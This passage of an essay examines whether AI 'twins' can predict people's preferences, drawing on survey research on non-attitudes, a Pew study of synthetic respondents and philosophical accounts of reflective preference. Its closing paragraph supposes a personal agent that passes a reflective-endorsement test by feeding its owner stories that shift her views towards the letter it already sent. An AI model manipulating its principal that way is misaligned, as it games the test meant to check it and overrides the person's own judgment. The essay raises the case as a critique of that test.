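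The model implies that a question can change people's answers by bringing particular thoughts to mind. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, varied how survey questions framed four issues, and the pattern of support changed on two of them. He also expected such frames to make answers more stable, but found only modest evidence for that.

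To see what the model implies for prediction, suppose Joan has ten considerations about closing the road. Six favour closure, such as the children, the noise and the exhaust fumes, and four count against it, such as the ambulances and her drive to work. When she reads the question, three of the ten come to mind at random, and she gives the answer that most of those three support.

There are 120 ways to draw three considerations from ten. In 20 of them all three favour closure, and in 60 exactly two do, so Joan ticks "yes" with probability 80/120, or about 67%. If she answers again later from a fresh draw, she ticks "yes" both times with probability 4/9 and "no" both times with probability 1/9, so her two answers match 5/9 of the time, or about 56%. Always predicting "yes" would match her later answer about 67% of the time, which is more often than her own first answer does.

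This is true in general. If a person says "yes" with probability p, the best fixed prediction is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), and her two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A "yes" has probability p of being followed by another "yes", and a "no" has probability 1 − p of being followed by another "no". Her consistency is a weighted average of these two numbers, and an average can't exceed the larger of them. So

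max(p, 1 − p) ≥ p² + (1 − p)²,

with equality only when she never wavers or is split exactly evenly. The gap is widest when p is ¾, where the predictor is right 75% of the time and the person repeats herself 62.5% of the time.

Normalized accuracy can therefore go above 100%. In Joan's case, the predictor that always predicts "yes" scores 67/56, or 120%. A twin that reproduced her wavering perfectly, by drawing three considerations at random from the same ten, would match her answer only 56% of the time and score 100%.

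The same reasoning gives a range for the best score any predictor could have reached in Park and colleagues' survey test, where people repeated 79.5% of their answers. Suppose that a person's two answers to a question are drawn independently from the same odds. A predictor that knew the odds and always named the most likely answer would then match between 79.5% and 89% of answers. The upper limit is the square root of 0.795, because two matching answers are at least as likely as two occurrences of the most likely answer. The fullest prompted twin matched 72.8%, which is between 82% and 92% of the best possible score. Its normalized accuracy of 92% is the top of that range. If people remembered their earlier answers, or really changed their minds over the two weeks, the limits would be different.

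Predicting "yes" for Joan reflects that more of her considerations favour closure than oppose it. But she might not weigh them equally. If she cares more about the ambulances than about the other nine considerations together, she would say "no" whenever she thought of all ten, even though "yes" is the most accurate prediction of her quick answers.

### Could the preference have been there all along?

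Plott, who had failed to make the reversals disappear, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but that their choices express them only after practice, feedback and some reason to take care. On this view, inconsistent first answers in a laboratory don't show that people lack consistent preferences.

Some evidence suggests that a person who sells the same ticket twenty times may well find out what it is worth to her. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results, and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

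She may also just learn to avoid the penalty. To tell discovery from training, researchers need to check whether people who start with different valuations end up with the same one. Ariely and colleagues tested this by having 53 students bid against each other in small groups for the chance to earn money by listening to the noise. Within each group, bids moved closer together. But for a minute of noise, bids averaged 67 cents among people who had first considered 10 cents and $2.11 among people who had first considered a dollar, and the two sets of groups did not converge in further rounds. If that result is sound, people in a market can learn to agree with their neighbours without discovering what they want. Given the doubts about the size of these effects, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it much.

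Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis applies better to shopping than to Joan's survey. She can buy a different coffee every week until she knows which she likes. But the council will close her road at most once, and she has to answer the survey before she has lived with the closure.

In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen defended stored attitudes differently, arguing that much of the instability in survey answers comes from the questions. On his account, each answer is a settled attitude plus an error, and vague wording makes the errors large. In March, Joan might take the council's question to be about all cars, and in April only about through traffic, without having changed her mind.

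Errors of this kind tend to cancel when researchers average many questions about the same subject. Suppose that people's answers to one question correlate at only 0.4 with their answers to it a year later. If ten equally noisy questions all measure the same unchanging attitude, and the errors are independent, the correlation between the two years' averages is

(10 × 0.4) / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 0.87.

On individual questions these people would look fickle, and on the average they would look steady.

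Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) found that when they averaged people's answers to many survey questions on a broad area, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy, people's positions were well structured and stable. Averaging more questions made the measured positions more stable, until they were nearly as stable as people's attachment to a political party. The averages also predicted people's votes for president much better than single questions did. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* reports similar stability, after allowing for measurement error, in surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s that interviewed the same people repeatedly.

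These findings rule out the idea that most people invent their political views each time they are interviewed. They are less of a problem for Zaller and Feldman's theory. If Joan keeps the same ten considerations from year to year, six of which favour closure, the average of many small draws from them will also be stable, as both theories predict. Zaller conceded in a later essay that his earlier model left out some attitudes that political leaders find harder to shape.

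Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) note in discussing the averaging result that the stability is also clearest for broad subjects. An average over thirty questions about traffic and streets might show clearly that Joan leans towards quieter roads without showing whether she wants this road closed at these hours, which is what a personal agent writing to the council needs to know.

Averaging can't remove a preference reversal. It cancels errors that go in both directions, but the men who priced bets nearly all erred, if they erred, towards the long shot. A hundred pricing questions would produce a very stable estimate that they preferred long shots, and a hundred choices would produce a different but equally stable one. Achen's argument is convincing when people waver between "yes" and "no" on a badly worded form, but it doesn't explain why a change of method moves so many people the same way.

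### Which preferences people bring with them

The strongest signs of stored preferences come from comparisons between similar things. Nearly all the students ranked the two wines the same way, whatever their social security numbers. People asked for 28 cents to hear ten seconds of the noise, 49 cents for thirty seconds and 66 cents for a minute. In another of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, people ranked five minutes of the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that the milk had gone off. The random number that had changed their prices had no detectable effect on this ranking. They seem to have disliked the noise before they were asked about it, but made up the price on the spot.

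Broad political leanings also seem to be stored, as do tastes that people have tested repeatedly, like Joan's usual lunch. People are more likely to construct a preference when they have to put a number on something they don't normally price, trade off two different kinds of things, or judge a specific proposal for the first time. Many decisions that people might hand to a personal agent are of this kind, such as how much extra to pay for a direct flight or whether to accept a job with better pay and a longer commute.

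Joan probably has some preferences about her road before anyone asks and forms others only when asked. She may have wanted children to be able to cross safely, and disliked detours, for as long as she has lived there. But until someone asks, she may not have decided how long a detour she would accept for a safer crossing. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who survey the public on such trade-offs should work as architects, helping respondents build a value they can defend, rather than as archaeologists digging for one that is already there. A twin with a good file on Joan could report both of her long-standing wishes correctly. If it also reported how many extra minutes of driving she would accept for a safer crossing, the number might match what she would write on the form, but she would have had to work it out first.

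## What does a prediction mean when the person has never considered the question?

Joan has sat through detours and waited at a kerb with small children, so she has experience to draw on when a survey asks her to trade one for the other. On many questions people have much less to draw on, and some answer anyway. A *non-attitude* is an answer to a question on which the person holds no opinion. A twin can predict non-attitudes too, and each correct prediction adds to its score.

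### Answers with no opinion behind them

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The questions were about policies that politicians had fought over for years, such as foreign aid and school desegregation. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

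People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had simply changed their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better, because there was less time for opinions to change. Converse concluded that, on any one question, the public divides into people whose opinion never changes and people who answer at random.

Converse tested this on the question of whether the government should leave industries such as electric power and housing to private business. On his account, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews had no opinion, so their second answer should not help predict their third. The data fitted almost perfectly, and fewer than 20% of the electorate appeared to have a real opinion on the question. Other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

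If Converse was right, many of the people who looked consistent repeated their answers by chance. Suppose a share s of people have firm opinions and the rest answer by coin toss. The share who take the same side twice is then s + (1 − s)/2, and setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3. So 30% of people repeat their answer because they have an opinion, and 35% repeat it by chance. A twin that predicted every firm opinion correctly would match those 30% and, by chance, half of the remaining 70%, or 65% in all. Its normalized accuracy would be 100%, but more than half of its correct predictions would be of coin tosses.

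Few researchers now need to accept the model in that stark form. Tom Smith's *Nonattitudes* (1981) reviews the dispute it started. Achen and others blamed unstable answers on the questions rather than the people, and Robert Erikson reanalysed the same surveys and rejected a literal reading of the model. Converse had a good reply to the criticism of the questions. When people had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview, their answers to the standard question on it were nearly as stable as party loyalties, so the wording was evidently clear enough for them. Smith concluded that people range from having no opinion, through weak and changeable opinions, to settled ones, with no sharp line between. That fits the idea that people answer from whichever considerations come to mind, since a person may have many considerations about a question, or one, or none.

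### The Public Affairs Act

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a law that didn't exist, so that nobody could have an opinion beforehand. Interviewers said that some people wanted the 1975 Public Affairs Act repealed, and asked whether the respondent agreed. Respondents could volunteer that they didn't know, but the interviewers didn't suggest it. Smith reports that 33% took a side in the Cincinnati area. According to HuffPost, between 20% and 40% did so in national surveys about invented or very obscure laws. In one experiment, the share giving an opinion on the Act fell from 24% to 4% when Bishop's team offered the option of not having thought much about the issue.

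If a twin correctly predicts that one of these respondents will agree to repeal the law, it has predicted her answer but not something she wants, because the law does not exist.

The prediction may still reflect something real about the person. Smith describes people who favoured the Monetary Control Act, a real law on bank regulation that hardly anyone had heard of. Many seem to have favoured it because they opposed inflation and assumed from the name that the Act would fight it. A twin with data on how much these people disliked inflation could have predicted their answers on much the same basis, but the prediction would have reflected their views on inflation rather than on bank regulation.

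Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 people in Germany for their opinion of 14 organisations, six of which the researchers had made up. Without a "don't know" button, about 85% gave an opinion of the fictional "Environmental Court", and four times as many were positive as negative, so people weren't answering at random. Only about 40% gave an opinion of the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name gives no hint of what it might do. The average answer took only about three seconds, and quicker answers were more likely to be opinions. Adding a "don't know" button cut the share of opinions by about 35 percentage points.

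A famous name in a question can influence answers just as a suggestive title can. HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov asked about the fictitious Public Affairs Act again in an online survey with an "unsure" option, and only 15% took a side. Other respondents read that President Obama wanted the Act repealed, and 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When the question attributed the same proposal to Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats disagreed and 4% of Republicans did. A twin that knew someone's party could predict these answers fairly well. For many Republicans, it would correctly predict opposition to repeal when the question named Obama and no opposition when it named Republicans in Congress, but neither prediction would reflect a view of the Act itself.

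The problem also arises with real laws. Much of the public knew little about the USA Patriot Act, and *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* reports experiments in which simple changes to questions about the law greatly changed the opinions people gave.

### "She would say yes if asked"

When nobody has asked Joan a question, her twin's "yes" means that she would say yes if someone asked her. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a conditional true, and the disagreement matters most when her answer would depend on something trivial.

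In *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), Robert Stalnaker proposed a way to evaluate conditionals such as "If someone asked Joan, she would say yes." We imagine the situation most like the actual one except that someone does ask her. The conditional is true if she says yes in that situation, and false otherwise.

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis objected that there may be no single most similar situation. Suppose the council is considering a "street steward" scheme that Joan has never heard of. She would say yes to a form that began "Some of your neighbours support", and no to one that began "The council proposes". Neither form exists, and neither would require a smaller change to the actual situation. For Lewis, "she would say yes" is true only if she says yes in all the most similar situations, so it is false here. "She would say no" is also false, though it is true that she might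 give either answer.

Stalnaker later answered that in a tie like this there is no fact about which situation is most similar, so "she would say yes" is neither true nor false. It is still true that she would say yes or no, because that holds however we break the tie.

On Lewis's account, then, whichever option the twin selects for a question of this kind, the resulting claim about Joan is false. On Stalnaker's, the claim is neither true nor false, because the facts about Joan don't settle which answer she would give. A longer interview wouldn't help in either case. "It depends how you ask her" would be correct on both accounts, but a twin that must choose from fixed options can't return it.

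Accuracy tests can't detect the problem because they only use questions that Joan has been asked. Researchers need her answers to score the twin. Once a researcher has handed her a particular form, the closest situation in which someone asks her is the actual one, so Lewis and Stalnaker agree that "she would say yes" is true if she ticks "yes". But a personal agent is most useful on questions that nobody asks her, and a perfect test record doesn't show that those questions have a right answer.

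People have definite answers to many questions they have never considered, because trivial differences in how someone asks wouldn't change those answers. Nobody has ever asked Joan whether the council should store road salt in her kitchen, but she would say no however the question was worded and whatever her mood. When such differences would change her answer, a developer can still make the prediction definite by specifying more, such as the exact words of the form and the hour at which Joan reads it. But the prediction is then only about that form, and the agent has no reason to rely on that form rather than another when deciding whether to write to the council in favour of street stewards.

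### When only the experience could tell her

Joan could make up her mind about street stewards by finding out what they do. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that with some other choices, a person can learn what matters only by going through with them, and that doing so will change the person.

Paul's main example is having a child. Suppose Joan's daughter wants to decide whether to have one by comparing what her life would be like either way. Paul argues that she can't know what it is like to have a child until she has one, so she can't judge how good that life would be for her. Having the child may also change what she cares about most, so even a perfectly accurate report of how she would feel in ten years could describe someone with different priorities.

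The daughter's answer reflects a real attitude. She may have thought about the question for years and may give the same answer however anyone phrases it. A twin could predict that answer, and a good one might also predict how satisfied she would be later. But perhaps she would be glad of whichever life she chose, with a child or with the freedom of not having one. Then both predictions could be right and she would still not know which to choose.

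In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa object that people can estimate how good an experience will be without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never broken a leg can be confident that she would hate it. The daughter can likewise ask parents who resemble her, and a model trained on data from thousands of parents might estimate her future satisfaction better than she could. Paul answers that she would then be choosing based on other people's experience, when she had hoped to choose from her own point of view.

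The objection seems right about the daughter's ignorance of what parenthood is like, which other people can partly remedy. It is less convincing about the change in her priorities. The parents she consults have already been through that change, and hearing from more of them won't settle how much weight she should give to priorities she doesn't yet share.

### Twins that are rarely unsure

Ordinary survey questions often let a person with no view answer "not sure", but twins seldom choose that answer. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), people chose it 16% of the time on opinion questions that offered it. Their twins chose it 4% of the time, even though the model had been instructed that it was realistic not to know about some topics.

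Pew Research Center used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to build a twin for each of several thousand members of its regular survey panel. Each twin's file contained the person's demographic details, how they had voted, 71 of their answers from a survey the year before, and another model's short commentary on what all this implied. The twins answered three surveys from early 2026 one question at a time, in the order their human counterparts had seen, with each twin's earlier answers added to its prompt.

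One question was whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them. Pew Research Center found that 98% of the twins chose China, compared with 42% of the people. Another 24% of the people said both countries benefit equally, 10% chose the United States, and 19% weren't sure. Because at most 2% of the twins gave another answer, at least 17 of those 19 percentage points, or about nine in ten of the unsure people, must have had a twin that chose China.

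Part of the trouble comes from asking for a single answer. If a model had only the public's overall distribution of answers, its best guess for each person would be China. Every twin would then choose China and none would be unsure, even though the model represented the public's uncertainty exactly. This can't be the whole explanation, because on another question 77% of the twins said Canada's influence in the world had been getting weaker, compared with 23% of people. An answer that only 23% of people give is unlikely to be the most common one.

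The twins also got too many factual questions right. Across 13 questions, people were right about half the time and twins about 80% of the time. Nearly all the twins correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, but only 52% of people did. When a twin didn't give the correct answer, it almost always chose "not sure" rather than a wrong answer. That is a serious fault in a model of someone like Joan, whose "no" may have rested on a mistake about ambulances. A twin that never makes factual mistakes might still predict her "no", but it would have to do so on some other basis.

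Giving an agent more information about a person can help it reproduce some of the mistakes and "don't knows" found in real answers. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) used a European survey of people over 50 to compare agents given seven demographic facts about a person with agents given about 175 of the person's survey answers. One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. The agents with only demographics gave the correct answer, €2,420, almost every time, with far too few mistakes and "don't knows". The agents with survey answers came closer to the real mix of responses, though they were still too accurate. But when asked how much financial risk the person would accept, the agents with survey answers never returned "don't know", and the others did so only rarely. Privacy rules limited the team to a small model they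 could run on their own machines, Qwen 3 14B, so a stronger model might do better.

### Could a twin report that there is no settled view?

A defender of prediction can reply that these are faults in how developers use the models. Instead of a single answer, a twin could give a probability for each option, including "not sure", or report that Joan has no settled view. Probabilities would have been more informative than 98% for China, and Park and colleagues found that their twins' probabilities were well calibrated.

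Calibration, however, is a property of a set of predictions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 residents a 60% chance of supporting the street stewards, and 60 of them tick "yes". The model is perfectly calibrated. Perhaps 60 residents firmly support the scheme, 40 firmly oppose it, and the model's predictions don't separate the two groups. Or perhaps all 100 are undecided, and each would tick "yes" on six days out of ten. A single survey can't distinguish these cases, because about 60 residents would tick "yes" in both.

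Running each twin many times and counting its answers doesn't settle the matter either, and the count also depends on a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

Asking the residents twice would help show whether their views are firm. If they all have firm views, they will all repeat their answers. If they are all undecided and answer afresh each time, the share who repeat will be 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. A developer could therefore have the model also predict the chance that Joan would tick "yes" on two separate occasions. A prediction of 60% would mean that the model represents her as having a firm view, with a 60% chance that it is "yes". A prediction of 36% would mean that it represents her as undecided. Researchers could check these predictions against retest data, which Park and colleagues already have for a thousand people.

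Even asking the same question again later would not identify everyone who lacks an opinion. Smith points out that people who read a meaning into an invented law would probably read the same meaning into it next time and give the same answer. To identify them, the researcher would also have to change the wording, as HuffPost did by changing who wanted the Act repealed.

Training a model to predict "don't know" is difficult because people's use of that answer depends on the form of the question. Smith cites experiments in which the share choosing "don't know" typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points when the question offered it. The answer also covers different states of mind. In the 1956 election survey, about 60% of the people who took no side said they had no opinion, while 34% said that they weren't sure or that it depended. A personal agent would need to distinguish between these states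 in its owner. If Joan has never thought about which day the council collects her bins, she may be happy for the agent to pick one. But if she has lain awake over whether to close the road, she probably won't want the agent to write to the council about it without asking her first.

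## What makes a preference reflective, and could a predictor find it?

Asking Joan first is only a partial safeguard. If she is still lying awake over the road, the answer she gives her agent tonight may not be one she would stand by in a month. The task of predicting her reflective preference depends on what counts as adequate information and thought, and philosophers disagree widely about that.

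### What reflection has to involve

Joan drives to the station, ten minutes' walk away, because it is easier, but she wishes she cared less about convenience. Her wish is a second-order desire, which is a desire about what to desire. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt writes that only people seem to form such desires, although other animals have desires and make choices, and some may even deliberate.

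Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains his distinction with the example of two drug addicts who both crave a drug and take it. One wants his desire to abstain to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should win. A program could correctly forecast every dose both men take and still miss this difference. On Frankfurt's account, a predictor has to find out which desires a person wants to act on. Joan's driving record wouldn't help with that, but a remark in her interview might.

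The predictor also needs a rule for when to stop looking for further desires about desires. Joan's wish to care less about convenience may come from wanting to impress the couple opposite, and she may dislike that in herself too. A desire doesn't settle what she wants just because it is about another desire. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later articles place more emphasis on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of these higher-order attitudes rather than others.

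Other philosophers focus on what people don't know. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Philosophers who hold full-information accounts set aside such a desire and consider what she would want if she knew the facts.

Richard Brandt's version, from 1979, counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) sums up as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, while nobody urges or rewards any conclusion. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, repeats Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles, who should ask whether he would prefer the new job after going through this process.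 If only a dread of the city from a bad childhood holiday holds him back, and the dread would fade as he went over the facts, it shouldn't count. A colleague who had lived there for ten years might give the same answer, "I dislike Los Angeles", and still dislike it after going over the facts. A predictor has to know where each dislike came from to tell the two apart.

Peter Railton's 1986 version asks what a fully informed Joan would want the real Joan to want. If we asked only what the informed Joan would want for herself, we would miss that the real Joan has every reason to read the traffic counts, since the informed Joan already knows them and has no wish to read them. The informed Joan serves as an adviser who is "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and makes no errors of reasoning. Murphy (1999) points out that this is more demanding than Brandt's version,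 which requires only established facts. A predictor would need to know a great deal about the road as well as about Joan. If the adviser's opinion depends on whether traffic would move to the street beside the school, nobody can forecast it reliably from Joan's file alone.

Railton was defining what is good for a person, which isn't quite the same as what she would favour on reflection. A fully informed Joan might support closure for the sake of other people's children, even though it made her own life a little worse. Sobel notes that accounts like Railton's usually exclude some informed desires from a person's own good, partly to leave room for self-sacrifice. An agent writing to the council in Joan's name should presumably include those desires.

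David Lewis drew on both traditions in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989). Roughly, he held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, he followed Frankfurt in holding that to value something is to desire to desire it, and his ideal conditions are "full imaginative acquaintance". Joan would have to imagine properly both the quiet evenings and the detour in the rain, and the predictor would have to foresee what she would then want to want.

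Lewis also suggested that a person might be unable to imagine several values properly at once. Suppose Joan can fully picture the children playing only when she isn't thinking about the ambulance, and can fully picture the ambulance only when she isn't thinking about the children. A predictor could then be right about her reaction to each without learning how she would trade one against the other.

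### One more answer to predict

All these accounts define what a person really wants or values by how she would respond under some condition, and predictors forecast responses. Joan fills in the council's form on a Tuesday evening. On these accounts, her reflective preference is the answer she would give after reading the traffic counts and sleeping on them. That answer is harder to forecast because more happens before she gives it, but researchers can score some forecasts of this kind by giving people information and time for discussion and then asking them again.

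If someone asks Joan today what she will think after a month of considering the road closure, she has to predict the answer too, and she isn't obviously better placed to do that than the predictor. She has never spent a month thinking about a road closure, and a model that has learned how thousands of people respond to traffic counts might do better. So anyone who says a predictor couldn't find Joan's reflective preference has to explain how Joan could find it without spending the month thinking.

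On this argument, predicting an answer and knowing a reflective preference differ only in degree. The argument is good, and it is most convincing for modest amounts of reflection, because researchers can ask Joan after a month and check the forecast. But nobody has ever been fully informed in Railton's sense, so researchers can't check a forecast of what a fully informed person would say. Sobel reports a common complaint that it would be impossible to know much about what a highly idealized person would want. A defender can extrapolate from the modest cases to the extreme one, provided that further reflection keeps leading towards the same preferences.

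### Two months with the same facts

Reflection might not lead to a single conclusion. Suppose Joan judges the road closure on children's safety, where it is 3 points better than the open road, and on emergency access, where it is 3 points worse. At first she gives both the same weight and is undecided. But whichever she first experiences first-hand comes to matter twice as much to her as the other, so she ends up favoring the closure if that is children's safety and opposing it if that is emergency access.

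In one version of the month, she first visits the couple who live opposite, whose daughter was nearly hit by a van, and visits the ambulance crew later. Closure then scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 3 = +3, so she supports it. In the other version, she rides with the ambulance crew first and hears about the van afterwards. Closure then scores 1 × 3 − 2 × 3 = −3, so she opposes it. She ends both versions knowing the same facts and believing nothing false. Going over the facts again doesn't change her view in either version, because her weights have settled.

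Asking the same question twice can show that a person has no settled view, but it wouldn't reveal this, because in either version Joan would repeat her answer every time. A predictor could forecast both months correctly and still have no single answer to report as the one she would reach on reflection.

How the facts are presented to her raises a similar problem. Velleman objects to Brandt that the same fact can be presented accurately in different ways, with different effects on what a person wants. Joan may be unmoved by a table of near misses but kept awake by a film of one of them. Brandt's requirement that the facts be vivid doesn't tell us which vivid presentation to use.

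Rosati (1995) calls views like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts, because they rely on an informed self who surveys all the lives a person might lead and picks the best. She doubts that anyone could do this. How someone responds to a fact depends on her character and concerns, so the advisor must have a particular character, and an advisor with a different character might recommend a different life.

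*Against utilitarianism* reconstructs an argument that Sobel himself made against full-information accounts in 1994. To compare possible lives, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, the memories alter the later ones. She can't find out what it is like to have known only one street while she remembers fifty others. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she has verdicts from many selves and no obvious way to combine them. Loeb adds that learning enough would take lifetimes, and that limiting the adviser to the science of her own day would implausibly make a person's good depend on the date.

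These objections are strongest against comparisons between whole lives, and Joan's road requires far less than that. For a choice like hers, a defender might say that a proper procedure would cancel out the effects of order. The philosopher David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asks what "proper" could mean here. People charge a watch because they want it to show the right time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and they would lose this reason to charge it. Similarly, if Joan's response after reflection makes something good for her, there seems to be no independent truth that better conditions would help her reach.

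In a 2009 reply to Enoch, Sobel argues that the conditions are meant to give the person an accurate understanding of what each option would be like. He compares them with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can do this without knowing which flavour she will prefer.

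This answers Enoch's charge that the conditions lack a rationale, and it suggests a method. A developer could simulate Joan's month many times with the facts in different orders. If she ends up supporting closure in nearly every version, it is reasonable to call that her reflective preference. If the results are divided, the twin should report that she has no reflective preference on this question. A comment on *Against utilitarianism* defends a similar result for whole lives. It argues that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. A simulator has an advantage over Joan here, because she can go through the month only once.

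The comparison with ice cream has a limit, because Joan can't return to the state she was in before she met the ambulance crew. A taster can roughly reset with a glass of water, so varying the order reveals a taste she already had. For Joan, the order helped determine what she cares about, so averaging over the orders wouldn't uncover an older preference.

### Is there a preference beneath the errors?

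Psychologists have found many ways in which irrelevant details affect people's choices. Some economists propose to strip out these influences and satisfy whatever preferences remain. *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), by the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, argues that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent shut inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in the inner agent.

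"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" discusses a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. It is hard to say what mistake he is making. He may know exactly what cake and fruit are and how each will affect his waistline. Even with unlimited attention, memory and self-control, he might still feel more like cake when it was in front of him. Correct reasoning doesn't determine which one he should feel like eating, so removing his errors may not leave a settled preference for either.

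A developer can instruct a twin to answer as the customer would if he made no mistakes, and the twin will always return something. But if the customer has no such preference, the answer must come from elsewhere, such as associations with sensible eaters in the training data. Checking the twin's ordinary predictions would not reveal this, because the twin might still correctly predict "cake" for one counter and "fruit" for the other.

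Some mistakes are easier to identify. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road. An observer can see that these visitors want to cross safely and are looking the wrong way, without having any theory of what they ought to want. Joan's belief that closure would keep ambulances out, if it is false, is the same kind of mistake. A predictor can reasonably correct it and work out what she would then say.

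In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel propose a cautious rule for the choices that remain after such mistakes are set aside. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose the council tries two accurate forms with different wording. On both, Joan chooses a closure in school hours over an open road. On one she also chooses full closure over an open road, and on the other the reverse. The rule ranks the school-hours closure above the open road but leaves full closure and the open road unranked. If Joan had delegated the matter, her agent would have grounds to support the school-hours closure and to take no position on full closure.

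The rule doesn't rank cake and fruit for the cafeteria customer either, which seems right. But it may leave unanswered many of the questions that people would most like to delegate. Together, the two arguments suggest that a predictor can sensibly correct false beliefs about the options, but shouldn't assume that every inconsistency hides a consistent preference.

### Deciding what to want

Joan might accept corrections to her beliefs and still object if a twin announced the conclusion she would reach. If, as Moran argues, she settles what she wants by thinking about the road, a forecast of her conclusion doesn't replace that thinking.

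In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to quit. If the gambler looks at himself as an observer would, his resolution is one more piece of evidence about what he will do, and a weak one given his record. He may correctly predict that he will gamble again tonight. But he still has to decide whether to go, and he can't learn from his record whether going is a good idea. If he relies on the prediction instead of deciding, he has given up on his resolution.

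A perfect prediction would likewise give Joan little reason to favour closure, because "You will favour closure" contains no information about ambulances or children. When she makes up her own mind, she also commits herself to defending her view or giving it up. A twin could list the reasons she would offer, but that wouldn't commit her to any of them.

Telling Joan the prediction can also make its accuracy meaningless. If she always does the opposite of what the twin predicts, no prediction it tells her can be correct. If she instead adopts whatever view it predicts, "you will favour closure" would be correct, but so would "you will oppose it". A twin whose owners all deferred to it in this way could have a perfect record without having any information about them.

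A defender of prediction can reply that a friend can know how Joan will vote without having the right to fill in her ballot paper. Joan's decision has causes, including her reasons, and a predictor that models those reasons and keeps its forecast to itself could be right about it. People also sometimes discover what they want. If Joan is wondering whether to move to the coast, she might picture a wet February day there and realize that she doesn't want to go. Someone who knew her well could have told her that before she pictured it.

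The reply rebuts the claim that a decision can't be foreseen. But the friend knows what Joan will want, and an agent that acts today needs to know what she wants today. The difference hardly matters if Joan has nearly made up her mind, but if her view still depends on whom she talks to first, the agent is acting on a preference she doesn't yet have. This objection is weaker when the person won't be making a decision, as with an unconscious patient.

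### Judging from a state that the system helped to produce

A personal agent that works for Joan for years will also influence the preferences it is trying to predict. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build this into their account of how AI systems should behave. They represent a person's preferences at time t as a state, θ_t, which changes along with her beliefs and circumstances, partly in response to what the AI does and how it presents things. They call the whole course of events up to a final time T a trajectory, τ.

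They define reflective endorsement as the degree to which the person supports the trajectory when she looks back on it from her final preferences, θ_T. Her dissatisfaction, D(τ; θ_T), is high if she would judge some readily available change to have been better. The system's conduct passes this test if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that its designers are willing to tolerate.

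Unlike Railton's adviser, the judge here is a real person at a specific date, so researchers can ask her. But the result can depend on the date chosen. If Joan supports closure at the end of the month and opposes it again by spring, a letter in favour passes at the first date and fails at the second. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and mention requiring endorsement over a longer window, but they keep a single date for simplicity.

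The test can also be too easy to pass, because people adapt to their circumstances. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that what matters is how a person feels about a life while she is leading it, not how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. Joan might be content after a year on either kind of street, like the daughter who would be glad of whichever life she chose. In that case, both outcomes would pass the test.

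A worse problem is that the system can pass by changing the views of the person who judges it. Suppose that Joan's dissatisfaction runs from 0 to 10 and that ε is 2. Based on her old survey answer, her agent writes to the council against closure. If she then chose her own reading, she would come to favour closure and rate her dissatisfaction at 7, so the agent would fail. But if the agent instead spends the month after sending the letter showing her stories about delayed ambulances, she ends the month firmly against closure and rates her dissatisfaction at 1, so the agent passes.

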